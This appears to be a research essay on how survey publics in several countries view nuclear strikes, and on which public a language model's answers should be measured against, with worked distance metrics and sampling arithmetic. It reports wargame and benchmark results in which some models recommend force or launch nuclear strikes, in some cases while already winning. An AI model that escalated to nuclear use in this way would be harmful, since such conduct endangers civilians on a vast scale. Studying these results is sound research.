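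Experience of war could raise or lower support for nuclear strikes. German aversion to military power is consistent with the country's defeat in two world wars, but Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, is among those where most people would approve of American nuclear retaliation on their behalf.

Possession can't explain any difference among Americans, Britons, the French and Israelis, because all four countries have nuclear weapons. It might help explain differences between them and other publics, since people may get used to a weapon their own government keeps. But possession tends to accompany threat, because threatened countries are more likely to have built nuclear weapons. Possession can also only affect people in this way if they know about the weapons. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people worldwide are unsure whether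 their country has any, though strong majorities in the nuclear-armed states answer correctly.

General support for military power doesn't match the ranking on nuclear strikes either. In the survey by Gravelle and colleagues, the French and the British both scored modestly below Americans on support for military power, but the French support nuclear strikes about as much as Americans do, and only the British support them less. The two studies surveyed people years apart, so this comparison is only suggestive.

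The failed experiment in India shows what evidence is needed to explain a difference between countries. The researchers suspected that weak democratic norms were the reason, and they had measured these norms in advance. Across all seven countries, people with weaker norms reacted less to whether the target was a democracy. Indians had the weakest norms of any sample, averaging 2.82, compared with 3.23 elsewhere. Within India, people with weaker norms also seemed to react less, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. All three findings support the explanation, but the researchers still thought India's long conflict with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for much of its history, might be part of the reason.

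Without measurements of this kind, comparing countries can't show why they differ, because there are too few of them. Four countries give only three independent gaps, and any three candidate causes that vary differently from one another can always be weighted to fit those gaps perfectly, even if they have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. With five candidate causes, many combinations fit equally well.

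Surveying more countries would help, but it would take many of them. If a single national trait had a correlation of 0.5 with support for a strike, which is strong by the standards of social science, researchers would need about 29 countries for an 80% chance of detecting it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so surveys about a strike by people's own government can't cover 29 countries unless they ask some respondents to imagine that their country has nuclear weapons.

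Researchers can make more progress by comparing thousands of people within each country than by comparing a handful of countries. They can randomly vary how dangerous the enemy is in the story, and measure people's moral values before they read it. They can't randomly assign people to a history of war or to a nuclear-armed state, so the evidence on those two causes will probably remain limited.

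## Whose opinions a language model reproduces

Researchers have compared language models' answers with those of national publics on hundreds of questions about religion, family, trust and politics, but apparently never on whether to use nuclear weapons. Any claim that a model's answers about nuclear strikes resemble those of Americans, or of any other public, therefore rests on indirect evidence.

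National opinion can affect a model's answers at several stages. Some countries produced far more of the training text than others. The developer then pays people to rate the model's answers, writes principles for it to follow and decides which subjects it should avoid. The user chooses the question's language and may tell the model to answer as a citizen of a particular country.

### What the training text contains

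Much of the text used to pretrain language models comes from the web. The technology investor Tunguz (2026) puts the English share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, at 46%. Perhaps one person in five speaks English, so the language's share of the archive is more than twice its speakers' share of the world population. Developers filter these pages and add other material, so the share in any particular model's training data may be higher or lower.

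An English share of 46% doesn't mean that 46% of the opinions are American or British. Indians, Nigerians and the Dutch also write in English, and many Americans have never published anything. People who write a lot also count for far more than people who write little. Take a made-up town of 100 people who write only about a proposed nuclear strike. Five of them write 90% of the text, and all five support the strike. Of the other 95, 38 support it, or 40%. A survey would find 43% support, but the share of supportive text would be

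0.90 × 100% + 0.10 × 40% = 94%

The people who write at length about nuclear strikes are also an unusual group, mostly strategists, historians, journalists, novelists and campaigners. In Payne's wargames, Claude and Gemini typically discussed nuclear use in terms of whether it would work, and the models treated total annihilation, rather than first use, as the line to avoid crossing. Payne suggests this may reflect Cold War strategy texts, which often treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or the models' lack of the fear that holds people back. The games can't separate these explanations, but if the first is right, the models were reproducing the views a small profession held several decades ago, which the American public may never have shared.

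Some evidence about pretraining comes from early versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released before it began tuning its models heavily. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that GPT-3 could overwrite or even reverse the values in a text, in culturally predictable ways. Heavy tuning can't explain this, so the pretraining text probably does.

### How far apart two sets of answers are

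To say that a model resembles one public more than another, researchers need a measure of the distance between their answers. The simplest is the difference in approval rates, but it ignores how strongly respondents approve or disapprove. Suppose a public's answers on a four-point scale, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", split 20/30/30/20, and a model's split 0/50/50/0. Approval is 50% for both, although 40% of the public feel strongly and the model never gives a strong answer.

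The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of shifting that turns one set of answers into the other, counting both how many answers move and how many steps they move. Here, 20% of the public's answers have to move one step inward from each end of the scale:

0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.4 scale points

The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, when everyone in one group picks the first answer and everyone in the other picks the last. Dividing the distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. For the distance of 0.4 here, the score is 1 − 0.4/3 = 0.87.

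The Jensen–Shannon distance, the other common measure, ignores the order of the answers. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 10/40/40/10:

distance = √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)]

In this formula, p is the share of the public that gives each answer, q is the model's share and m is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The example gives √0.236, or 0.49.

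| Model's answers | Approval | Wasserstein distance from the public | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/50/50/0 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 50/0/0/50 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0/100/0/0 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice for questions about a nuclear strike. If an entire public strongly approved, a model that always answered "approve" would be 1 point away and one that always answered "strongly disapprove" would be 3 points away. The Jensen–Shannon distance would be 1 for both.

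Neither measure shows whether a model is more or less hawkish than the public. If 56% of Americans prefer a strike to an invasion, a model that picks the strike 46% of the time is as far from them as one that picks it 66% of the time. Telling these two models apart requires the percentages as well as the distance.

### Raters, principles and policies

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It used the Wasserstein similarity score to compare their answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

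The models are long obsolete, but the study is still useful because it included some that had only been pretrained and others that had also learned from human ratings:

| Group of Americans | Similarity to davinci (pretrained) | Similarity to text-davinci-003 (tuned on human ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
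| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model tuned on human ratings, text-davinci-003, was less similar to all four groups, though the drop was about half as large for liberals as for very conservative people. This seems to be because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. On contentious topics, it tended to give the most common answer among liberals and moderates without reflecting the disagreement within those groups. For example, it put 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. OpenAI may also have made other changes between the two models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

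Santurkar and colleagues note that the raters OpenAI described for a related model were mostly young and college-educated, that many were from Southeast Asia, and that almost none were 65 or older. In the Iran experiment, older Americans and Republicans were more willing to use nuclear weapons. If raters' views carry over into a model's answers about war, these raters probably made those answers more restrained.

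It is less certain whether the raters' views carry over to the model. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, studied an Anthropic model whose raters were mainly North Americans and roughly matched the US census. Anthropic had also trained the model on a short list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some encouraging it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers were surprised to find that the amount of training on human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

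Post-training seems to matter much more for nuclear weapons. In the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, the version of GPT-4 without post-training took nuclear actions, while the finished version took none. But training a model to avoid encouraging violence would produce this result whatever country its raters came from. A cautious model may therefore reflect a company's safety policy rather than any public's opinion.

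Governments can shape a model too. An article from The Economist, quoted at length in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), describes pronounced biases in Chinese models, for example on the Tiananmen massacre. An evasive answer about Tiananmen is evidence of what the Chinese government permits, which may be quite different from what Chinese people think. The article adds that the inner workings of Chinese models tend to be public, while most Western models are less transparent and their slants are harder to detect.

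Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% among the tuned models in these tests, even on questions where developers had encouraged the models not to take sides. Counting refusals would therefore miss most of the influence that company policy has on the answers.

### Which countries the early models resembled

Durmus and colleagues gave their model 2,556 questions from the Pew Research Center's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs in about 100 countries. The model's answers, compared using the Jensen–Shannon distance, were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far from those of every public. For example, when asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%,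 while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations, also using the World Values Survey. GPT resembled people less in nations that were culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score. The resemblance was more strongly correlated with a country's income per person (0.85) and with the UN's Human Development Index. GPT's answers may therefore have been those of rich countries in general as much as those of the United States in particular. GPT was also an outlier among all the nations in some respects, so even the nation it most resembled was not necessarily a close match.

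*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only ten questions to place 107 countries and territories on a two-dimensional map, along with five GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (which includes tolerance of diversity and concern for the environment).

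| Study | Closest to the model | Farthest from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues, GPT | United States, Uruguay | Ethiopia, Pakistan, Kyrgyzstan |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | Jordan, Libya, Ghana |

The evidence supports the broad claim that the models resembled rich Western countries more than poor or Muslim ones. People often describe these results more narrowly, as showing that models have American values, but GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 on a map where Jordan was 4.10 away.

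### A thousand answers from one model

Atari and colleagues collected a thousand GPT answers to each question, roughly as many as a survey would collect from a country. This is a sensible way to see how much a model's answers vary, but treating a thousand answers from one model as a sample of a thousand people leads to several mistakes.

The spread of a model's answers depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how often it picks a less likely answer. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If a model approves of a strike with a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 the figure is

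0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%

The temperature setting has no equivalent in surveys of people. By lowering it toward zero, a researcher can raise "public support" in this model from 60% toward 100% without changing the model or the question.

Margins of error can also mislead. If a model chooses a strike in 400 of 1,000 runs, the usual formula gives 40%, plus or minus 3 points. That margin reflects only the uncertainty about how often the model chooses the strike when given that exact prompt. Another thousand runs would narrow it, but wouldn't show how the model responds to a reworded question or what any group of people thinks.

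A survey also links each person's answers to different questions, while separate runs of a model do not. Because Sagan and Valentino had asked the same people about the death penalty and a nuclear strike, they could show that supporters of the first were more likely to support the second.

Some researchers try to simulate individuals by telling the model to be a different person in each run, such as a retired nurse in Ohio. Using models as survey respondents in this way is called *silicon sampling*. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) describes the idea behind it, which is that models have absorbed so much from human writing that it might be possible to sample their answers as one would sample a population. The method restores variety, but that variety reflects how the model portrays different kinds of people. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as members of particular American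 groups, most models' answers came somewhat closer to those groups' opinions, but the models still matched some groups much better than others.

### Current models and Chinese models

In the largest recent test, The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models in 2026. Most landed in the self-expression half of the values map, according to Tunguz, and they clustered in its secular corner, far from most of the world's countries. The general lean that Tao and colleagues found in older GPT models evidently persists several generations later and also appears in other companies' models.

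The models did not group by country, however. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was similar to Qwen 3.6 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-4o was similar to DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model. Yet Tunguz describes DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same developer, as dissimilar. He concludes that the choices a company makes in training matter more than where it is based. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is good evidence that location can't be decisive, though it doesn't show which training choices were responsible.

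*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) looked at models' moral values, including their views of 19 actions such as euthanasia, terrorism and divorce, and concluded that US values persist in Chinese models. This could happen if Chinese developers rely heavily on English text or train partly on the output of American models. Whatever the cause, a model from China may not answer as the Chinese public would.

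Models don't group by country in nuclear scenarios either. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that ERNIE had the lowest rate of nuclear threats and use and GLM had the highest. Both models are Chinese, and their rates differ by 15 points, so a single "Chinese" rate would describe neither. In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain.

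Russian developers may have had more success in reproducing local attitudes. A news report by Герцен (2026), *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, describes a study by Russian researchers, who found that models pick up the values of the people who train them, above all in post-training. The study also found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, which are tuned inside the country, reproduce the Russian context more accurately. But a model could easily know a country's context without matching its public opinion.

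### Asking in Russian, or as a Russian

Users can try to get a national perspective by asking in that country's language, but in the 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, the model's answers to questions in Russian were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. The Russian researchers found that the language of the question affects the answer more than the choice of model does. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that a matching language typically brings a model closer to the country's values. These findings are compatible because language can change an answer a lot without making it match the opinions of the people who speak it.

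Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English. The obvious explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons often discusses Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the survey by Sukin and colleagues, most Japanese respondents strongly rejected the idea that nuclear use can be moral, yet most also approved of American nuclear retaliation. A model that became cautious in Japanese would match the public's moral judgment but might differ greatly from its view of retaliation.

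The alternative is to assign the model a nationality. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, first without mentioning a country and then as someone from Russia would answer:

| Answer | Model by default | Model answering as a Russian | Actual Russians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally unacceptable | 0.8% | 73.9% | About 31% |
| Morally acceptable | Not reported here | 0.5% | 42.1% |

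Telling the model to be Russian made it much more conservative than Russians are. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* compares this kind of error to human stereotyping. A model with little information about a culture fills the gaps with patterns from the data it has most of, much as people overgeneralise about groups they rarely meet.

Assigning a model a nationality works better on broad averages. Tao and colleagues found that it moved GPT-4o closer to the real position of 71% of countries and territories, and GPT-4-turbo closer to that of 81%. For GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland, where the model had already been very close, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

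*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found a different error. The models gave different countries very similar scores, which were near the middle of almost every scale and clearly different from the real survey values. A model that did this with nuclear strikes would make Britons and Israelis look far more alike than they are, while one that stereotyped them, as the Anthropic model did with Russians, would exaggerate the gap. Without a survey of the real publics, a researcher couldn't tell which had happened.

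### When the format matters more than the country

All of these results depend on a model having fairly stable answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. They used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and varied only the order of the options (from "very important" down or from "not at all important" up) and whether the model replied with a number or the full text.

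On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A model that resembles Germany when the options are listed in one order could therefore resemble another country when the order is reversed.

The comparison is a little harsh, because the order of options affects people too, and the researchers did not measure how much it affected these publics. Tao and colleagues also averaged over ten wordings and saw no systematic pattern in their effects. But those wordings only replaced "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person", which is a much weaker test than reversing the options.

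Khan and colleagues also tried assigning nationalities, and their results were worse than Tao's. With a simple instruction, the distance between models and people was on average 6.14 times the distance between the publics of different countries. After software had optimised the prompt using examples of real answers, the ratio was still 1.94. Another country's survey would have been a better guide to what Pakistanis think than one of these models asked to answer as a Pakistani. The two studies may disagree because Tao and colleagues reduced ten answers to a position on a map, where errors can cancel out, while Khan and colleagues compared the answers question by question.

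Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o values the lives of people of some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a four-point scale that forced the model to favour one country. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, for all 11 countries. The same could easily happen in a nuclear vignette that asks a model to weigh its own country's soldiers against foreign civilians. The apparent partiality might vanish if the model could answer that the lives count equally, so researchers should ask the question with and without that option before concluding that the model is as partial as any public.

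### Advice to Britain and advice to China

A scenario can name a country without assigning the model a nationality. A model playing a British survey respondent should answer as the British public would, but one advising the British government may be working out what is in Britain's interest, or what Britain would normally do.

The best evidence on this kind of advice is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which the think tank CSIS and Scale AI produced before their nuclear benchmark. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers filled in different countries to make 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models in English. In a typical scenario, one country declares a border treaty void and must decide whether to accept its neighbour's refusal to renegotiate or send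 troops into the disputed area.

When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B each recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern largely held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared, so it doesn't come from giving the United States and Britain more dangerous scenarios. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports results for eight models and includes France among the countries that receive more escalatory advice.

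These models were not reproducing public opinion about nuclear strikes, since Britons were the least supportive of the four publics that Dill and colleagues surveyed. According to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, the benchmark concerns conventional escalation, so the models could still match British opinion about conventional force. But nobody gave the scenarios to people, so that match is untested. The choice of model can also matter as much as the country. Llama 3.1 8B recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama 3.1 70B in the scenarios with three choices.

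The nuclear benchmark reversed the position of the United States, which received far fewer nuclear recommendations than North Korea. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. The models and scenarios had also changed, but one simple explanation fits both results. News and history are full of American military interventions and North Korean nuclear threats, and a model trained on them may recommend to each country what that country is known for. If so, the advice reflects the reputations of governments and may have little to do with the opinions of their citizens.

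### From other opinions to nuclear ones

*Hidden Topics* (2026), the closest thing to a survey of models on nuclear use, ran list experiments on three models. It compared how many statements they agreed with when a list did and didn't include approval of a nuclear strike. Of the sensitive topics tested, Gemini approved least of the nuclear strike, and Claude Sonnet approved least of discrimination. Approval of mass surveillance was clearly above zero for all three models. Adding a harmless statement didn't change the count, which suggests the method worked. But the experiment had no human respondents, so it can't show which public Gemini or Sonnet resembles.

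There are good reasons to distrust the remaining option, which is to infer from other topics. To test whether one part of a culture predicts the rest, Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from only one or two of them. The results were close to random guessing, both for real survey data and for answers from models, and became reliable only when the researchers used most of the dimensions. Similarly, Santurkar and colleagues found that two OpenAI models that were generally liberal gave conservative answers about religion.

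The values map is based on ten questions that don't mention war. It places the United States and Britain in the same English-speaking group, but in the survey by Dill and colleagues, Americans' views on nuclear strikes were closer to those of the French than to those of the British. Even if a model fell exactly between the Americans and the British on the map, its position would not show which of them it would match on a nuclear strike.

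A direct test would give the same vignette to a range of models and to people in several countries, vary the order of the options, and compare the full distributions of answers. The vignette would have to be new, because newspapers and journals have discussed the Iran experiment since 2017, and a model that answers as Americans did may have learned the published result.

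## Which public a model should be measured against

In Touchent's board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of its English runs when it was already winning. The right group of people whose answers to compare with that rate depends on the purpose of the comparison.

A researcher who wants to explain where the model's answers come from needs to compare it with the people who wrote its training text, rated its answers or drew up the principles it learned from, however unrepresentative they are. To predict what would change if the model advised its staff or took over some of their work, a defence ministry needs to know how those staff would answer. A regulator may want to judge whether the model's conduct is acceptable, but it isn't obvious that any group's answers can settle that.

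Researchers face a similar problem in pluralistic alignment, the effort to build models that reflect disagreement among people instead of one approved answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that work in this field often mixes up what a model should do about disagreement, whose preferences count, and what evidence would show that the model had succeeded.

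### Representing opinions and making decisions

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three things a model could do about disagreement:

- **Overton pluralism:** it presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate.
- **Steerable pluralism:** it faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
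- **Distributional pluralism:** it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional goal as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is an answer, g is the group of people, and the two sides are the model's and the humans' probabilities of giving that answer. If x is the choice between invading Iran and destroying an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon, and g is the American public, the model should choose the strike about 56% of the time.

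That goal makes sense for a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it is a strange one for a model that decides whether to strike. A model making that decision would destroy the city in 56 of every 100 identical crises if it reproduced American opinion, and no government makes such a decision by lottery. If it instead followed the American majority, it would strike every time. Wu and Bodhwani accept that reducing many preferences to one can be useful when a system has to choose an action.

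Overton pluralism seems better suited to an adviser. A minister who asks about the war with Iran would hear the case for each of the strike, the invasion and the peace deal. But somebody still has to decide whether destroying a city is a reasonable option, and its popularity alone can't settle that. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the suggestion that ordinary training may already encourage Overton pluralism, because long answers usually mention several views. Most tests of models would miss this behaviour, since a test that accepts only one option from a list can record only one view.

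Few researchers have tried to make a model's answers match a population's. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes one attempt. Separate models simulate different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, and another model combines their answers, weighting each community by, for example, its share of the population. The method works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. A model of Republicans that exaggerated their support for nuclear strikes would distort the combined result even if the weights were perfect.

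### Americans and other English speakers

The American public is the usual human baseline because researchers know so much about it. For most countries they have only one or two percentages, but they know how Americans' answers about the same imaginary war change with the weapon, the death toll, the offer of a peace deal and a question about ethics. A model is much less likely to match all of those results by luck than to match a single number. Another reason for using Americans is that American companies built many of the leading models.

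Americans are only about 4% of the world's people, so a study that compares a model with them overgeneralizes if it reports a result about "humans". They aren't obviously the best public for explaining a model's answers either, since GPT-4o's values were closer to those of Finns than to those of Americans. The case for using Americans is strongest in early tests. If a model chose the strike equally often with and without a peace deal, it would differ clearly from Americans, and there is little reason to think other publics would ignore the deal.

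English speakers across all countries look like a better baseline for explaining a model's answers, because English makes up nearly half of a major source of training text. But nobody surveys them as a group, so researchers would have to decide how much weight to give Americans, Britons, Indians and Nigerians. The relative weights of Americans and Indians would hardly matter in the experiments by Schwartz, where 53.8% of Americans and 55.7% of Indians approved when their own country destroyed a terrorist laboratory. Adding Britons could matter more, because they were consistently less supportive than Americans in the four-country study.

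Results from Touchent also suggest that English text can't explain very much by itself. These are the launch rates in the scenario where the model is already winning:

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

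All four models must have been trained on much of the same English text, yet their rates in English range from 0% to 100%. Most of that difference presumably comes from what each company did with its model. Switching from English to French made Sonnet more restrained and Gemini less so, which means that moving away from English has no consistent effect.

Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so the differences between languages could have come from the translations. To check this, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Sonnet had to reason. Sonnet's launch rate was 93% when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, so language does affect its choices. A researcher could reasonably use English speakers to test a theory about training text, for example by checking whether a model matches their views more closely in English than in Japanese,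 but calling them the model's natural public assumes that the theory is true.

### The country that a model plays or serves

If a model plays Britain in a wargame or advises the British government, it seems natural to compare it with the British public. This is steerable pluralism, with a country as the perspective. Another country's public is a poor substitute, as Schwartz's results show. Americans were 14 points less likely to approve when Russia destroyed the laboratory than when the United States did. That is an outsider's view of a Russian strike, and a model playing Russia should not be expected to share it.

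Measuring a model against the public is problematic because the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Horschig points out in Inkstick that majority support for stronger gun laws in the United States has had little or no effect on federal policy. Governments can also ignore public opinion in a nuclear crisis, when there may be no time to consult anyone.

The public still has some influence, because officials in Britain and the United States were more willing to endorse first use when they learned that the public supported it. But if a ministry wants to predict what a model would change, it should compare the model with its own officials and officers, and treat public opinion as one influence on them. Lamparth and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they put national-security experts and models through the same crisis separately, although they offered no nuclear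 option.

The right comparison also depends on whether the model serves a state or only plays the part of one. If the Pentagon has a model play the Russian president so that American officers can practise against it, the model should resemble Russia's leaders. The finding that 28% of Russians would agree with a strike in the Baltics is weak evidence of how often those leaders would order one.

Some states have no public that researchers can compare a model with. Nobody can run a trustworthy survey of North Koreans about their government's weapons, and Touchent's "Alpha" and Payne's two superpowers are invented, so they have no citizens. For an invented country, researchers would have to give real people the same instructions and crisis history that the model received, and report who those people were.

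Even where good surveys exist, a national total can conceal large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that gets the groups exactly backwards, with 20% and 80%, still produces the correct total of 50%. The same could happen less dramatically in Israel. In the earlier made-up example, 60% of Jewish Israelis and 30% of Arab Israelis supported a strike. A model that put the shares at 55% and 50% would be 20 points wrong about Arab citizens, but would get the national total exactly right:

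0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54%

National baselines have a more serious flaw as a moral standard. Around 70% of Indians chose a nuclear reply to a conventional attack by Pakistan, while about half of Pakistanis chose one to a conventional attack by India. A model that recommended a nuclear reply 60% of the time would therefore seem restrained compared with the Indian public but aggressive compared with the Pakistani public. That difference helps predict how the model would change the advice each government receives, but it would be absurd to let the model recommend more nuclear strikes to India because more Indians support them.

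### An average for the world

Nuclear war could harm people far beyond the countries fighting it, through radioactive fallout, failed harvests or a wider war. That is the best reason for comparing a model with public opinion worldwide, including the opinions of people who live where the bombs would fall.

Sukin and colleagues come closest to doing so. Across their full sample, 53% approved of American nuclear use after a conventional attack on an ally. But they surveyed 815 people in Belgium and 1,419 in India, which has more than a hundred times Belgium's population. Pooling the answers gives each Belgian about 70 times as much weight as each Indian.

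Weighting can change average approval noticeably. Approval after a conventional attack was 43% in India, 54% in Indonesia and 59% in Japan. The average is 52% if each country counts equally, but about 46% if each person counts equally, because India has far more people than the other two combined.

Missing countries cause a much bigger problem. Suppose the surveyed countries hold 40% of the world's people, and 45% of the people in them support a strike. This group then contributes 0.40 × 45% = 18 percentage points to the world average. If nobody in the other countries supports the strike, the world average is 18%. If everybody there does, it is

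18% + 0.60 × 100% = 78%

The true average could lie anywhere from 18% to 78%. In general, if the surveyed share of the population is c and support there is s,

c × s ≤ world average ≤ c × s + (1 − c)

The gap between the limits is 1 − c, the share of the world's people who live in countries without a survey. Interviewing another 10,000 Americans would not change it, but a good survey in China, which has about 17% of the world's people, would narrow it from 60 points to about 43.

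The 40% in this example is close to the real figure. A little over 40% of the world's population lives in the 23 countries where Sukin and colleagues asked about American nuclear use.

Of course, nobody expects support to be 0% or 100% in every missing country. National approval after a conventional attack ranged from 30% to 67% in the main 20-country comparison. If the average in the missing countries also fell within that range, the limits in the example would tighten to

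18% + 0.60 × 30% = 36% and 18% + 0.60 × 67% = 58%

That is much more useful, but it depends on an assumption about billions of people nobody has surveyed. Even with a precise average, we would know little about any particular public. A model at 48% might match the world average exactly and still differ by nearly 20 points from both the most and the least supportive countries.

### The whole range of national results

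Researchers can report how a model compares with each surveyed public instead of choosing one. Readers can then see whether the model is unusual compared with all of them or only with, say, the British. This avoids treating any one country as the standard or guessing about countries that weren't surveyed.

But almost any model will look normal if the range is wide enough. When national approval runs from 30% to 67%, models at 35% and 65% both fall "within the human range", though they would behave very differently. Adding more countries also can't narrow the range, so a model that looks extreme today may look ordinary after the next survey.

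Chance widens the range too. If true support were exactly 50% in each of 20 countries, and each survey had 1,000 respondents, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest results would differ by about 6 points on average, or 3.7 standard errors. With 250 respondents in each country, they would differ by about 12 points. The 37-point range that Sukin and colleagues found is far too wide to come from chance alone, although some of it comes from asking different countries about different wars.

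Giving the model's position within the range solves part of the problem. "More willing than 18 of 20 publics" is more informative than "within the human range", and adding one more country can't change it much. This is the best of the five baselines for a general claim about how willing a model is to use nuclear weapons.

### One model, several verdicts

The four-country study shows how the assessment of a model can depend on which public it is compared with. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes one of the study's scenarios, in which terrorists in Libya are preparing a chemical attack on the respondent's capital that could claim 3,000 victims. A conventional strike has a 45% chance of destroying their laboratory, and a nuclear strike has a 90% chance. Either strike would cause 2,700 casualties.

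If a model supported the study's strikes exactly as often as Americans do, the study's findings imply that it would be more willing than the British to support them, about as willing as the French, and in many scenarios less willing than the Israelis. A journalist could truthfully write that the model is more hawkish than people, no different from them, or more restrained, depending on the public used for comparison.

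Agreement on one scenario is also weak evidence that a model thinks about the problem as people do. In the table, the row for the publics uses the four-country team's published results, and both models are invented:

| Who is answering | More effective nuclear strike, few foreign deaths | 100,000 foreign civilians die | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the four countries | About half or more support it | Almost a third | Falls by roughly 15 points or more |
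| Model A (invented) | 50% | 50% | None |
| Model B (invented) | 30% | 12% | Falls by 18 points |

Model A's level of support is roughly right in the first scenario, but it doesn't change in response to civilian deaths. Model B's support is too low in both scenarios, but the deaths change it about as much as they change the public's. If the real war turned out bloodier than the one in the test, Model B would better predict how public support would change.

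India and Pakistan are a clearer example, because the two publics reacted differently to the same change. Pakistani support for a nuclear reply rose from about 50% after a conventional attack to 76% when India had already used a nuclear weapon, while Indian support stayed at around 70% whether or not Pakistan had used one. Suppose a model chose a nuclear reply 50% of the time in both cases. It would match Pakistani support after a conventional attack but miss the rise of about 26 points, though that rise may be somewhat overstated. Like Indian support, its rate would not depend on whether the other side had used nuclear weapons first, but it would be about 20 points too low.

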